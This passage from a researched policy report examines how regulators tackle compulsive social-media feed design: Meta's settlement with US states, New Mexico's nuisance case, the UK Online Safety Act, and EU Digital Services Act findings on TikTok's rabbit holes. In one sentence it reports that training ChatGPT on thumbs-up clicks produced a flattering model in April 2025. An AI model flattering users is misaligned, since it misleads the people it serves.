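None of the main terms changes what the ranking optimises. For the first two hours, Meta can keep choosing the posts she is most likely to react to. Her feed stays personalised unless she switches to the chronological one, and autoplay stays on unless she or a parent turns it off. Companies normally make a setting the default when they want people to use it, and the settlement does this with hidden like counts.

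The limit does change the reward for holding her attention. Meta gains nothing from features that would keep her scrolling beyond the second hour, but it gains as much as before from keeping her on the feed for an hour instead of 50 minutes. A Gallup survey in 2023 found that American teenagers spent an average of 0.9 hours a day on Instagram, so the limit will probably not affect most of them. It suits a harm that falls mostly on a minority of heavy users, as in the example of the vulnerable 100,000, but will do little about a small harm to everyone.

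Nobody can measure the effects yet. Meta has until late December 2026 to introduce the pauses and offer the chronological feed, and until late February 2027 to complete many of the other changes. The time limits then last for five years, or for the rest of the ten-year term if rivals adopt similar ones.

### Who counts as a teenager

These protections depend on knowing which users are under 18. Within a year, Meta must apply an age check to every user in the participating states. If it buys a commercial method, that method must not mistake more than 10% of users aged 16 or 17 for adults, or more than 3% of those aged 13 to 15. If Meta builds its own, the limits are initially 14% and 7%. With Meta's own method, as many as 140,000 of every million 16- and 17-year-old users could at first go without the protections.

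People who open a new account and have not passed an age check within 14 days get the teenage version, whatever age they gave. This protects children who lie about their age, but it also treats some adults as children until they prove their age. Someone who fails a face scan or an identity check can try each method only three times in 24 hours.

An age check resembles the know-your-customer checks that DNA suppliers use, but the company uses it to decide which version of the product to supply, not to detect a suspicious purpose. It can therefore work where nobody means harm, although millions of innocent people must hand over information about themselves. The settlement requires Meta to delete data collected only for age checks once it is no longer needed.

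ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age assurance architecture* points out that the deal also gives Meta legal protection for its age checks. Another company that builds the same system cannot assume it will have the same protection.

### Waiting for the rivals

A teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok. Meta therefore has a reason to want the same rules for its competitors, much as DNA suppliers that screen their orders want screening to be compulsory. In a statement on the day of the settlement, Meta (2026) said the protections would be "truly effective" only if TikTok and YouTube adopted them too.

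Under the agreement, Meta's limits become stricter only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept equivalent rules. The daily limit would then fall to one hour per app, within the same two-hour total, and the night block would grow to cover 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. The rivals can accept the rules by signing with a state, by coming under a new law, or by adopting them voluntarily and having an auditor certify it.

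Meta must pay the extra $5.02 billion only if this happens and, broadly, each of the three rivals with annual profits above $10 billion also owes the state at least as much as Meta's conditional payment. Otherwise, Meta keeps the money. The states therefore have a financial incentive to pursue the other companies.

The agreement allows for new competitors, but its definition excludes products whose main function is messaging, gaming, video editing, virtual reality or an AI chatbot. Keeping the list short is practical, because any one company on it could block the stricter limits for everyone by refusing them. But a teenager who leaves Instagram at ten at night might spend the next two hours with a companion chatbot that also learns from what keeps users coming back. The stricter limits could take effect without the chatbot's maker accepting any.

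### New Mexico's public nuisance case

New Mexico took Meta to trial alone. In March 2026, a day before the verdict in Los Angeles, a jury in Santa Fe found that the company had misled users about young people's safety and ordered it to pay $375 million. Much of the case concerned misuse of the platforms by child predators, but it also concerned harm from the platforms' design.

The state then asked a judge, sitting without the jury, to treat Meta's conduct as a *public nuisance*, an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. Examples include blocking a highway or polluting a river. The usual remedy is *abatement*, in which the court orders the defendant to stop the problem or pay to remove it. The judge ordered Meta to put $567 million into a fund for teenage mental health and to introduce protections for teenagers in the state.

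Public nuisance law fits diffuse harms unusually well because the injured party is the community. The state can therefore seek money for treatment without identifying which teenagers became ill because of Instagram. This money, called abatement, is meant to reduce the harm that remains, whereas a consumer protection penalty punishes a company for what it said or did.

The two New Mexico awards total $942 million, or roughly $440 per resident. California's guaranteed share of the multistate settlement is about $39 per resident. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, considers the multistate settlement weaker than his state's result, according to Fortune (2026).

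But Meta has signed an agreement with the other states, while it has said it will appeal in New Mexico. Nuisance claims have a mixed record on appeal. Oklahoma won $465 million from Johnson & Johnson over opioids in 2019, but the state's supreme court overturned the award two years later, saying nuisance law did not extend to the marketing and sale of a lawful product. The court feared that extending it could expose makers of almost anything harmful to unlimited liability.

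### School districts and the remaining claims

School districts are suing on a similar principle, for the costs that troubled pupils impose on them. In a district of 3,000 pupils, the figures from the earlier example would mean that 360 become depressed instead of 300. If each case costs the district $2,000 in counselling, it could claim $120,000 for the 60 extra cases without saying which pupils they were. It would still have to persuade a court that the RR is 1.2 and that the apps caused the extra cases.

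No jury has decided such a claim against these companies. Novak Jones (2026) reports in *Snap settles with two teens during trial* that the first school district chosen for trial settled with all of them. Morris, citing Bloomberg, reports in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million* that about 9,800 cases are pending against the four largest companies, including some 2,000 from school districts. If each of the other 7,800 claimants won as much as Kaley, the total would be about $47 billion.

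The companies have avoided another verdict since Kaley's. A plaintiff known as R.K.C. settled with Snap, TikTok and YouTube before an August trial, then dropped the claims against Meta. Two more teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B., were due to go to trial in November but settled with all four companies. Bloomberg's sources said Meta paid two teenagers a total of $7 million. That averages $3.5 million each, less than Meta's $4.2 million share of Kaley's award.

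The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) notes that settling spares the companies' executives further testimony and keeps internal documents out of public view. Settlements have also given courts few chances to decide how far a design claim can go under Section 230, or what proof of causation is enough. Kaley's appeal may resolve some of these questions. The next test trials are due to begin in March 2027. Florida, which rejected the states' settlement as too small, says it will take Meta to trial on its own.

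## The duty of care in the UK's Online Safety Act

American courts have dealt with Meta one claimant or group of states at a time, usually years after the harm began, while the UK has relied more on a regulator. Its Online Safety Act of 2023 began as a proposal to treat a social network like a workplace, whose owner must take reasonable care of the people in it even if nobody has yet been harmed. Parliament enacted a narrower law, which is strongest on harmful posts and weakest on harms such as lost sleep, which no single post causes.

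### An idea from factory safety

*Online harm reduction* (Woods and Perrin, 2019) compares a social network to an office, a bar or a theme park. The company builds the space, and its decisions about software and rules influence what people do there. Lorna Woods is a professor of internet law at the University of Essex, and William Perrin played a leading role in creating Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator.

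The proposal for an online duty of care was modelled on the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires every employer to protect employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Employers assess the risks and choose their own precautions, because the 1974 Act doesn't specify them for every machine. Inspectors can order improvements, prohibit dangerous work or prosecute.

Suppose a bottling plant is loud enough to damage its workers' hearing over many years. The manager doesn't want anyone to go deaf. A worker who is hard of hearing at 50 may blame the plant, but he has also been to a lot of rock concerts, and some people lose their hearing without much exposure to noise. To win a negligence claim, he would have to show that the company's carelessness caused his loss. An inspector would only have to show that the plant is too loud and that the company could reasonably have done something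 about it.

Woods and Perrin proposed a similar duty for social networks, with Ofcom as the inspector. Companies would have to protect their users from reasonably foreseeable harm. To a lesser degree, they would also have to protect people who had never joined, such as a woman whose former partner posts intimate pictures of her.

A duty of care addresses the "no wrongdoer" problem by making whoever runs the service responsible. A company would breach the duty by neglecting a foreseeable risk, even if it meant well. The company's knowledge would still matter, as it does for employers, who do not breach their duty by failing to guard against an unknown danger. But the regulator would not have to prove malice, whereas Kaley's lawyers had to prove it to win punitive damages.

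The duty of care also deals with diffuse causation. Woods and Perrin explain that because the regulator enforces a general duty, the issue of causation for a particular individual "falls away". Their proposal gave individuals no right to sue for a breach, but it let approved organisations bring "super-complaints" to the regulator. The regulator could consider harm across the whole service, including losses too small for anyone to take to court.

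Disputes over what would have happened otherwise are harder to avoid. Woods and Perrin relied on a version of the *precautionary principle* that British government risk specialists published in 2002. It lets regulators act when there is good reason to believe that something may be harmful and science cannot settle the matter in time. Under their proposal, the regulator and the company would agree how to measure a harm, the company would spend money on reducing it, and they would measure it again and repeat the process.

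Measuring something twice doesn't show why it changed. If a platform turns off autoplay in June and teenagers report sleeping longer in August, the school holidays may be the reason. The same problem arises in deciding what is "reasonably practicable", since a company can decline a precaution that costs far too much for the good it does. Suppose that turning off autoplay for a million teenagers would cost a platform £5 million a year. Each extra hour of sleep would cost about 8p if the teenagers each slept ten minutes longer a night, but nearly £5 if they slept ten seconds longer. A regulator needs some idea of which figure is closer to the truth, even though it no longer needs to know what happened to any one teenager.

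### What Parliament enacted

The Act has separate duties about illegal content and content harmful to children, rather than a single overarching duty of care. The government had planned duties about material that is legal but harmful to adults, but dropped them in November 2022 after critics said they would suppress lawful speech. Woods and Perrin's list of harms had included harm to democracy, but the Act gives Ofcom no general power over a ranking system that makes politics more hostile by promoting lawful posts, as critics say Facebook's did in 2018.

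For the content that the Act does cover, the system works like this:

1. The company assesses how likely its users are to come across illegal content, and how likely children are to come across harmful content. It has to consider how the design of the service, including its algorithms, affects those risks.
2. It takes proportionate steps to reduce them.
3. Ofcom publishes codes of practice that recommend particular measures. A company that adopts the measures recommended for a duty counts as complying with that duty, which lawyers call a *safe harbour*. It may do something else instead, but then it has to be able to show that this satisfies the duty.
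4. Ofcom can demand information, investigate, and fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. At Meta's 2025 revenue, the maximum would be around $20 billion.

The codes deal directly with *recommender systems*, the software that selects and ranks posts. Where the risk is high enough, companies should keep pornography and posts that promote suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds. They should also show children less material that is violent, hateful or bullying. Under the code on illegal content, some companies that already test ranking changes on users should check whether a change would expose people to more illegal material.

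Some evidence suggests that recommendations have improved. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, created YouTube accounts for fictional 13-year-old girls in the US, the UK and the EU, and had each account watch a video about eating disorders. About one in three of YouTube's next recommendations were harmful in 2024, but only one in nine in 2026, according to The National's *UK embraces social media curfews for teenagers* (2026), which credits the British and European laws for the change. However, these averages include the US, which has no comparable law. YouTube may have changed its system worldwide because of the European rules, or for some other reason.

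### A feed with nothing harmful in it

The Act can address some harms that build up gradually. Ofcom's codes for children cover posts that promote depression or shame people for their bodies, which may do little damage individually but a good deal when a child sees a hundred in an evening. However, the posts must still fall into a category that counts as harmful.

If a 15-year-old stayed up until midnight watching videos of cooking, football and a friend's holiday, her lost sleep would be hard to fit into the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content or its duties on content harmful to children. The Act does tell companies to consider, when they assess risks to children, features that affect how much children use a service, such as autoplay. A generous reading of this obliges a company to do something about a feed that keeps children awake, but on a narrower reading, long use matters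 only because it gives children more time to come across harmful posts.

The codes fit the narrower reading. Ofcom has identified autoplay and infinite scroll as features that encourage children to stay online, but its codes don't require companies to limit the time children spend on a harmless feed. Because of the safe harbour, a company that follows the codes has little reason to go further.

The government also seems to think the Act leaves a gap. Its consultation *Growing up in the online world* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2026), opened in March 2026, proposed "going beyond illegal and harmful content" to consider how long children spend on their devices and what they would otherwise be doing. The Act protects adults even less, because its duties on lawful but harmful content cover only children.

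### Fines for missing age checks

Ofcom began enforcing the first duties in March 2025. A year later, it had opened investigations into companies responsible for more than 90 services. Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's head of online safety, told a House of Lords committee on 6 October that the regulator had issued 31 fines to 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million. Only two providers had paid, and their combined £135,000 was less than 2% of the total.

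In a typical case announced in September, Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for failing to answer a request for information. In early December, Cybernews' *Ofcom hits porn sites with $1.1M in fines over age verification failures* reported similar fines against four more providers, totalling £875,000. All the affected sites had blocked British users.

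These cases are more like the misuse policies than the bottling plant. The law specifies a kind of material, pornography, and a group who must not see it, children, and Ofcom can visit a site to see whether it checks ages. Ofcom does not have to estimate how much the pornography harmed any child, or judge how a company ranks its posts.

Most of the early targets were small services based overseas. Griffiths expects large companies to be more likely to pay, and notes that they usually have UK assets that Ofcom can pursue. Ofcom can ask a court to cut off a site's income or block it, but not merely because the owner has ignored a fine. Griffiths suggests that Parliament change this and let Ofcom order urgent temporary action without going to court.

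Ofcom often prefers private pressure with the larger platforms. The regulator, which oversees more than 100,000 companies, says in *Our approach to online safety supervision and compliance* that formal investigations take time and other methods can often prevent harm sooner. It also says that many of the larger companies are not yet doing enough. Supervision may well be faster, but outsiders find it harder to judge, because when a company quietly changes how it ranks content, no published decision explains what the law required.

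Ofcom is still adding to the codes. In November it announced measures against child sexual abuse material, and it expects them to take effect from early 2027 if Parliament approves. According to CNA's *UK regulator orders tougher action on child abuse material*, platforms will have to ban users who create, upload or share such material and make more use of software that detects it. These measures address a clear case of misuse, in which there is an offender and an image to find.

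### A ban, a curfew and new default settings

To deal with compulsive use, the government turned to rules about particular features. In June 2026 it announced that social media companies would no longer be able to offer their services to children under 16. In July, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology added protections for users aged 16 and 17. By default, social media services must:

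- close to them between midnight and 6 a.m. and silence notifications during those hours;
- turn off autoplay;
- turn off personalised feeds.

Users can reverse all of these settings. The government intends to make the rules under the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, so it won't have to argue that a feed of harmless videos breaches the Online Safety Act.

Turning off personalised feeds addresses the ranking itself, which the American states' settlement with Meta mostly leaves alone. But the settlement requires a parent's permission to extend the daily limit, whereas a British 17-year-old will be able to switch everything back on. Teenagers who find it hardest to stop scrolling may be among the first to change the settings. In LBC's *Teenagers to face overnight social media curfew and infinite scrolling shut-down*, the head of the NSPCC, a children's charity, welcomed the defaults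 but said they would be a "sticking plaster" without stronger measures. The Conservatives' education spokesperson said that curfews teenagers could switch off would achieve nothing.

The government had some evidence for the curfew. Families in a pilot with more than 300 teenagers and parents reported better sleep and concentration, but the pilot was short and relied on their own reports. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology also cites research linking heavy social media use to poor sleep, but the link could also arise because teenagers who can't sleep pick up their phones. A default that anyone can reverse is a small enough burden to justify on evidence like this.

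The ban on under-16s needs better evidence because it takes away what children enjoy or rely on along with what harms them. Woods and Perrin had recommended the precautionary principle partly to protect against bans, so that risky services could continue under supervision while researchers learned more. The ban also works only if it keeps children out. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026) says the UK plans to follow Australia's model, but data from a parental-control app suggested in August that Australian under-16s were using Instagram and TikTok more, despite the ban there.

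Ofcom has found four reliable ways to check whether someone is 16, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom publishes assessment of age assurance methods*: matching a face to photo ID, using a digital ID service, checking through a bank, and estimating age from a face. All of them may require photo ID, which some 16-year-olds would have to get. The government had not published the first regulations by late November. It plans to publish them before the end of the year and start the ban in spring 2027.

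The Wellcome Trust, a health research charity, will fund studies of how the ban affects the mental health of tens of thousands of teenagers. Because the ban will start everywhere at once, no part of the country can serve as a control group. Researchers could compare teenagers just under 16 with those just over 16, but they would miss any change that affected both groups, as they would in the experiments on individual feeds.

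### Critics who want a broader duty

The Molly Rose Foundation campaigns in memory of Molly Russell, who died in 2017 at the age of 14. A coroner found that online material about self-harm and depression contributed to her death. The foundation's *A roadmap for a better online future* (2026) argues that the Act's structure discourages companies from doing more than the minimum. If a platform has five protections and the code recommends three, the platform can drop the other two and still comply. The foundation says that the codes should set a minimum standard for children's safety but have become the maximum.

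The Act also requires the measures in the codes to be clear, detailed and technically feasible. According to the foundation, Ofcom says these conditions prevent it from setting broader goals. The foundation wants Parliament to remove the conditions and the safe harbour, and to strengthen companies' obligation to reduce the risks they find in their own assessments. It would then add a general duty of care under which companies are judged by results, and a requirement to design services for children's wellbeing. Maeve Walsh, who worked on Woods and Perrin's proposal and now directs the Online Safety Act Network, has likewise criticised the codes for listing measures instead of requiring companies to deal with the risks they identify.

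The comparison with the 1974 Act supports these critics. An employer who discovers a hazard has to act on it even if no official code mentions it, whereas a platform that follows Ofcom's code can count as compliant even if it has discovered a hazard the code leaves out.

However, the safe harbour gives small services, such as a gardening forum, a clear way to comply. Most of the companies Ofcom regulates don't have Meta's researchers or lawyers. Ofcom can also enforce a specific measure more easily than a general goal, because it only has to check whether the company has adopted the measure. Parliament could keep the safe harbour for small services and remove it for the largest, which can afford to measure their own effects.

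The foundation opposes the ban on under-16s and says there is no strong scientific evidence on the effects of such bans. It worries that children will move to riskier sites, or be exposed to everything at once when they turn 16. Its own proposals would need evidence too. Wellbeing is even harder to measure than harm, and a regulator that judged companies by results would have to decide how much of any change in children's wellbeing was due to a feed.

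### Vague duties and lawful speech

Other critics fear that a broad duty would lead companies to remove too much. Suppose a lawful but unpleasant post earns a platform 1p, and its lawyers see a one-in-a-thousand chance that leaving the post up will add £100 to a fine. The expected cost is 10p, so the platform does better to delete the post. Most of the loss falls on the post's author and on people who would have wanted to read it.

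Woods and Perrin reply that regulators should judge the system, not individual posts. A company would not breach its duty merely because one bad post got through, just as an employer doesn't break the law every time someone trips. This approach works well for autoplay, which a company can switch off without assessing the videos' content. It works less well when the duty refers to kinds of content, because the company then has to decide which posts fall into those categories.

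Parliament narrowed the Act partly to protect free speech, but this left a law mostly about content. A rule on autoplay would have restricted speech less and done more about compulsive use.

Australia has now gone further than the UK. On 25 November 2026 its parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Bill, which takes effect in a year. The September draft required online services, including AI chatbots, to provide a safe environment "so far as is reasonably practicable", as Mondaq's *Digital Duty Of Care* (2026) notes, which is the wording of the British workplace law. Goel (2026), in *Australia's new digital law could cost Big Tech billions*, sets out the main provisions of the law as passed:

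- Companies must send the regulator a risk assessment at least once a year.
- They must notify it before making significant changes that could create new risks, including through addictive design.
- Users can choose a feed of the accounts they follow.
- People can sue a platform for breaching its duty, alone or as a group.
- The maximum fine is 5% of global turnover or A$109.2 million, whichever is greater.

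Advance notice lets the regulator ask for measurements before a change like Facebook's in 2018 reaches every user. The right to sue is contrary to Woods and Perrin's proposal. It gives individuals a remedy if the regulator is slow, but claimants seeking compensation will presumably have to show that the breach harmed them, which raises the problem of specific causation again.

The Australian law also lists kinds of content, such as material that encourages hostile attitudes towards women. Technology companies and free speech advocates consider its definitions too broad, according to Mint's *Google, Meta risk fines up to 5% of global revenue*, and the companies warn that large fines will encourage them to remove valid posts. In October the communications minister, Anika Wells, replied that the bill was about what platforms do, not what people say. The Straits Times' *Australia says it won’t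 let big tech have ‘unfettered’ access to kids* reports that the government had by then removed a clause allowing ministers to define harmful content. That removes one danger to free speech, but companies still have to interpret the remaining definitions.

### The American version and the First Amendment

The US Kids Online Safety Act would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent listed harms to users under 17, including eating disorders, bullying and addictive design. The Senate passed an earlier version by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but the bill stalled in the House of Representatives. On 5 August 2026 a Senate committee approved the latest version unanimously, and Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026) reports that the bill has 75 co-sponsors.

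In June, the House passed a different package by 267 votes to 117. It requires controls on features that encourage compulsive use but leaves out the duty of care, as Biometric Update's *US child safety bill advances as lawmakers debate age assurance, AI rules* explains. A March draft stated that the relevant section did not "impose a duty of care". The Senate bill's sponsors have rejected the House version, and neither bill had become law by early December.

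Civil liberties groups in both America and Australia object that broad duties could lead platforms to restrict lawful content. Biometric Update's *US Senate panel advances online child safety bill* reports that these groups also fear more intrusive age checks. Supporters answer that the duty concerns harmful products and design practices.

This dispute matters more legally in the United States, where courts apply a much stricter test to laws that regulate speech based on its content. European human rights law, which also binds the UK, lets a government restrict speech for listed purposes, such as protecting health, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate.

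California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 required companies to assess whether their designs could expose children to harmful material, and to plan how to reduce the risk. This requirement closely resembled the first two steps of the UK's system. In August 2024 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment, because it made companies judge lawful speech on the state's behalf.

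A second California law restricts personalised feeds for minors unless a parent consents. In September 2025 the same court declined to block that restriction as a whole, reasoning that whether a feed expresses a company's own message depends on how its algorithm works. A company could still challenge the restriction as applied to its own feed. The court did block a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default, which Meta later agreed to do in its settlement with the states.

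## The EU's case against TikTok and Meta over feed design

The UK's Online Safety Act is mostly about harmful posts, so it does little for a person who loses sleep scrolling through harmless ones. The European Union's Digital Services Act addresses that harm more directly because it holds the largest platforms responsible for risks from the design of their services. In 2026 the European Commission, which enforces these rules, used them against infinite scroll and autoplay, and then against TikTok's use of watch time to choose videos.

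### How the Digital Services Act works

The strictest rules apply to "very large" platforms and search engines, defined as those that 10% of the EU's population visit each month (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). These companies must assess the systemic risks from the design or use of their services, including their algorithms, at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks. They must also pay for independent audits, give researchers access to data, and offer users at least one feed that does not rely on profiling them.

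Besides illegal content, the Act's list of systemic risks includes negative effects on elections and civic debate, on public health and minors, and on people's physical and mental well-being. Lost sleep and more hostile politics could therefore count.

The Commission can order a company to change its practices and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. For Meta, the maximum fine would be about $12 billion, based on its 2025 revenue.

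To find a breach, the Commission has to show that a company assessed a risk poorly or did too little to reduce it. It doesn't have to show that anyone wanted the harm or find a user who suffered it. It can fine the company only if the breach was intentional or negligent, but that test applies to the company's duties under the Act, which it can neglect before anyone becomes ill.

The counterfactual is harder to avoid, because if the Commission calls a safeguard ineffective, it claims that users would have been about as badly off without it. But this claim is about users as a group, and part of it concerns what they saw, which is easier to measure than how they felt.

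The same duties cover misuse. On 3 December 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to assess and reduce the risk of scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram (The Brussels Times, *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules*). The scammers are obvious wrongdoers, but the Commission can act against Meta without catching any of them.

### Infinite scroll and autoplay

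The European Commission issued its first findings on feed design, against TikTok, on 6 February 2026. They were preliminary, so the company can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) names infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. Officials argue that these features keep "rewarding" users with new content and shift the brain into "autopilot mode", which research suggests may lead to compulsive behaviour.

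The Commission criticized TikTok's risk assessment for disregarding how long minors spent on the app at night and how often users opened it. TikTok can easily count both, and night-time use bears directly on lost sleep. The Commission also thought that TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss and that its parental controls demanded time and skill from parents.

The European Commission suggested that TikTok disable features such as infinite scroll over time, introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender system. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Gizmodo's *EU Says TikTok's Addictive Design Likely Violates the Law*.

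On 10 July the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Facebook and Instagram. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), Meta too had disregarded information about minors' use at night, and had not considered how optimising formats such as reels and stories could lead to compulsive use. Teenagers could easily dismiss even the time-management tools that Meta switched on by default. The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks and make its recommendations "less engagement-oriented".

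Meta disputes the allegations, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*. But less than seven weeks after the July findings, it agreed in its settlement with the states to a daily limit and a night block for American teenagers. It can evidently build stricter limits than those the Commission criticised.

Both sets of findings mention the recommender system, but neither says what it should optimise instead.

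### TikTok's rabbit holes

The findings of 6 November 2026 went further. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a loop in which the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of that kind TikTok recommends. The Commission calls the result a *rabbit hole* and considers it harmful when the videos are about topics such as sadness, isolation or body image.

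*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials said at a briefing that EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations, and that they knew of no regulator elsewhere that had. They had deliberately studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules, including the "what I eat in a day" genre. They said hundreds of these videos in a row could harm a vulnerable viewer, even though a single one might appear harmless.

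Investigators obtained internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They said they had not needed the exact algorithm. They keep their testing methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for the tests. The secrecy is sensible, but it prevents independent researchers from checking the results. TikTok can still challenge the evidence.

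TikTok already had safeguards, but the Commission thinks they don't work. The main one, *dispersion*, is supposed to stop the feed from recommending too many similar videos in a row. According to Martin, the Commission found that dispersion was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. Society for Computers and Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* reports that the Commission thinks "not interested" stops working because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to what users say they want.

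TikTok may have better evidence than the Commission about what its safeguards achieve. According to a Bloomberg report on an internal review, cited by Martin, the company withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Nobody can know whether the changes would have saved him, but TikTok could estimate their effect on users in general by comparing the control group with everyone else.

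The Commission suggests four changes to the feed:

- rely more on preferences that users state explicitly;
- stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations;
- make the user controls easier to find and use;
- test the algorithm regularly.

These are examples of what would satisfy the Commission, and TikTok can propose something else. So far the company has called the Commission's claims "fundamentally inaccurate" and said that it gives users direct control over what they see, according to a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *EU Escalates TikTok Probe Over Algorithmic Rabbit Holes*.

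The findings are confined to mental health. When asked whether rabbit holes might also radicalise people, an official said the evidence was strongest on mental health, according to 24 Chasa's *Еврокомисията обвини TikTok, че алгоритъмът му действа пристрастяващо на потребителите*, a Bulgarian article based on Politico's reporting. The Act lists harm to civic debate as a systemic risk, but the Commission still needs evidence of that harm.

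### A feed that ignores watch time

Most rules on feeds elsewhere limit how long people can scroll or what they may see, while the November suggestion would change what the system learns from. Suppose a 15-year-old who is feeling low watches several videos about loneliness. In a simplified ranking, each one she finishes adds one point to the topic's score, and tapping "not interested" subtracts ten. If she taps it but one video in ten is still about loneliness, and every video in her feed lasts 30 seconds, she will see ten more about loneliness within 50 minutes. Finishing all ten would cancel out the tap.

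TikTok's real weights aren't public, but weights like these would explain why the button stops working after a while. She presses it once, but every video she watches sends a new signal in the other direction. If the feed ignored viewing time, her request would count for much more, though likes and comments could still bring back videos about loneliness.

The drawback is that people rarely state their preferences. Someone who watches 30-second videos from eight until midnight gives TikTok 480 measurements of viewing time but may never press a button. A feed that ignored those measurements would be slower to find videos the person would enjoy but never think to request, such as ones about restoring old clocks. It would probably also be less absorbing, which would please the Commission but not a company that sells advertising.

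Users don't seem eager to take control, either. Only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose the feed without personalised recommendations, according to a Commission official cited by 24 Chasa. That would be 340,000 people if the share holds for all 170 million EU users mentioned in Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026). People may like personalised feeds, or few may know about the alternative or bother to look for it. A feed built on stated preferences would at least be a middle course, since it could still be personalised.

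What people say they want is also only a proxy for what is good for them, and a system that follows it can still cause harm. A teenager with an eating disorder may sincerely ask for more videos about weight loss. ChatGPT's thumbs-up button collected explicit preferences, and training on those clicks helped produce the flattering model of April 2025. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by users' stated preferences instead of predicted engagement, they found less anger and less hostility towards political opponents, but also signs that the ranking might reinforce echo chambers.

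Once stated preferences decide what people see, others will try to influence what people say they want. Creators already ask viewers to like and subscribe, and would presumably start asking them to tap "more like this". They could also disguise a video about extreme dieting as one about healthy recipes, which many more people would request. The company could choose when and how to ask its question. If TikTok tested 20 wordings and kept the one whose answers best predicted long sessions, it would indirectly be optimizing for watch time again. It could also give more weight to likes, comments or replays, which tend to go with long viewing. Facebook's 2018 formula partly moved away from time spent, but it ended up rewarding arguments in the comments.

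The new proxy would still have an advantage over the old one, because users could correct it and regulators could test whether the correction worked. The Commission could set up test accounts, tap "not interested" on a subject, and measure the share of similar videos over the next month. It might then require, for example, that the share fall by three quarters and stay there, which TikTok could not achieve merely by adding a button with no lasting effect. This would be the closest equivalent for a feed to the limit on grams of lead in a gallon of petrol. However, it would measure only what people saw, and someone would have to decide which videos count as similar.

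### Risk assessments that companies write themselves

The Act relies heavily on companies to describe their own risks. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how TikTok addressed this risk in its 2025 report. The company accepted that its recommendations could narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing could harm their well-being even if every video followed the rules. TikTok therefore knew about the risk by the time of that report, if not earlier.

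TikTok rated rabbit holes only as part of a broad category that also included extended use and dangerous challenges. It put the category's risk at "medium-high" before safeguards and "medium" after them. To support the lower rating, it cited the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules, so these removals don't show whether it works.

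Isola adds that TikTok never states in the report how much repetition it tolerates, and that it measures user controls by how many people adopt them instead of what they achieve. ECNL (2026), a European non-profit, found a similar gap in TikTok's reporting on fundamental rights. TikTok rated the remaining risk to those rights "medium" too, but gave no substantive information about the assessment behind that rating.

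The companies often know more than they publish. *Measuring Risk*, a report by KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, compares Meta's and TikTok's EU risk reports with internal documents from American lawsuits. Both companies had studied how recommendations and notifications prolong use, but their EU reports focused on harmful content. Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional "take a break" feature.

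Outside auditors are supposed to catch such omissions, but they have partly withdrawn from the areas the Commission is investigating. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that KPMG, TikTok's auditor, said it could not assess the company's measures to protect minors because regulators were already looking into them. Auditors argue that they lack information that the regulators have. An investigation that lasts years can therefore suspend the yearly audit of the same subject.

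Comparing reports is also difficult. TikTok and several other companies have changed how they score risks, and Meta merged its Facebook and Instagram assessments into a single report with 45% fewer pages. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, publishes an annual overview of the main risks. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the first overview as largely a descriptive compilation.

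One important merit of self-assessment is that failing to look for harm can breach the Digital Services Act, as the Commission's complaint about night-time use shows. American lawsuits, by contrast, can discourage companies from studying harm. A company can still publish very little of what it finds, but the Commission can demand its internal documents, as it did from both TikTok and Meta.

### Have any of the findings become final?

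By 3 December 2026 the Commission had made 20 preliminary findings under the Act but had fined only three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, a German news report. It fined AliExpress €550 million, Temu €200 million and X €120 million, none of them for the design of a feed.

The Temu fine is still a useful precedent. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that the Commission imposed it in May because Temu, an online marketplace, had not assessed its risks properly. TikTok and Meta have allegedly breached the same duty. But an inspector can test whether a toy on Temu is safe, while the Commission would have to defend a much more contestable judgement about compulsive scrolling.

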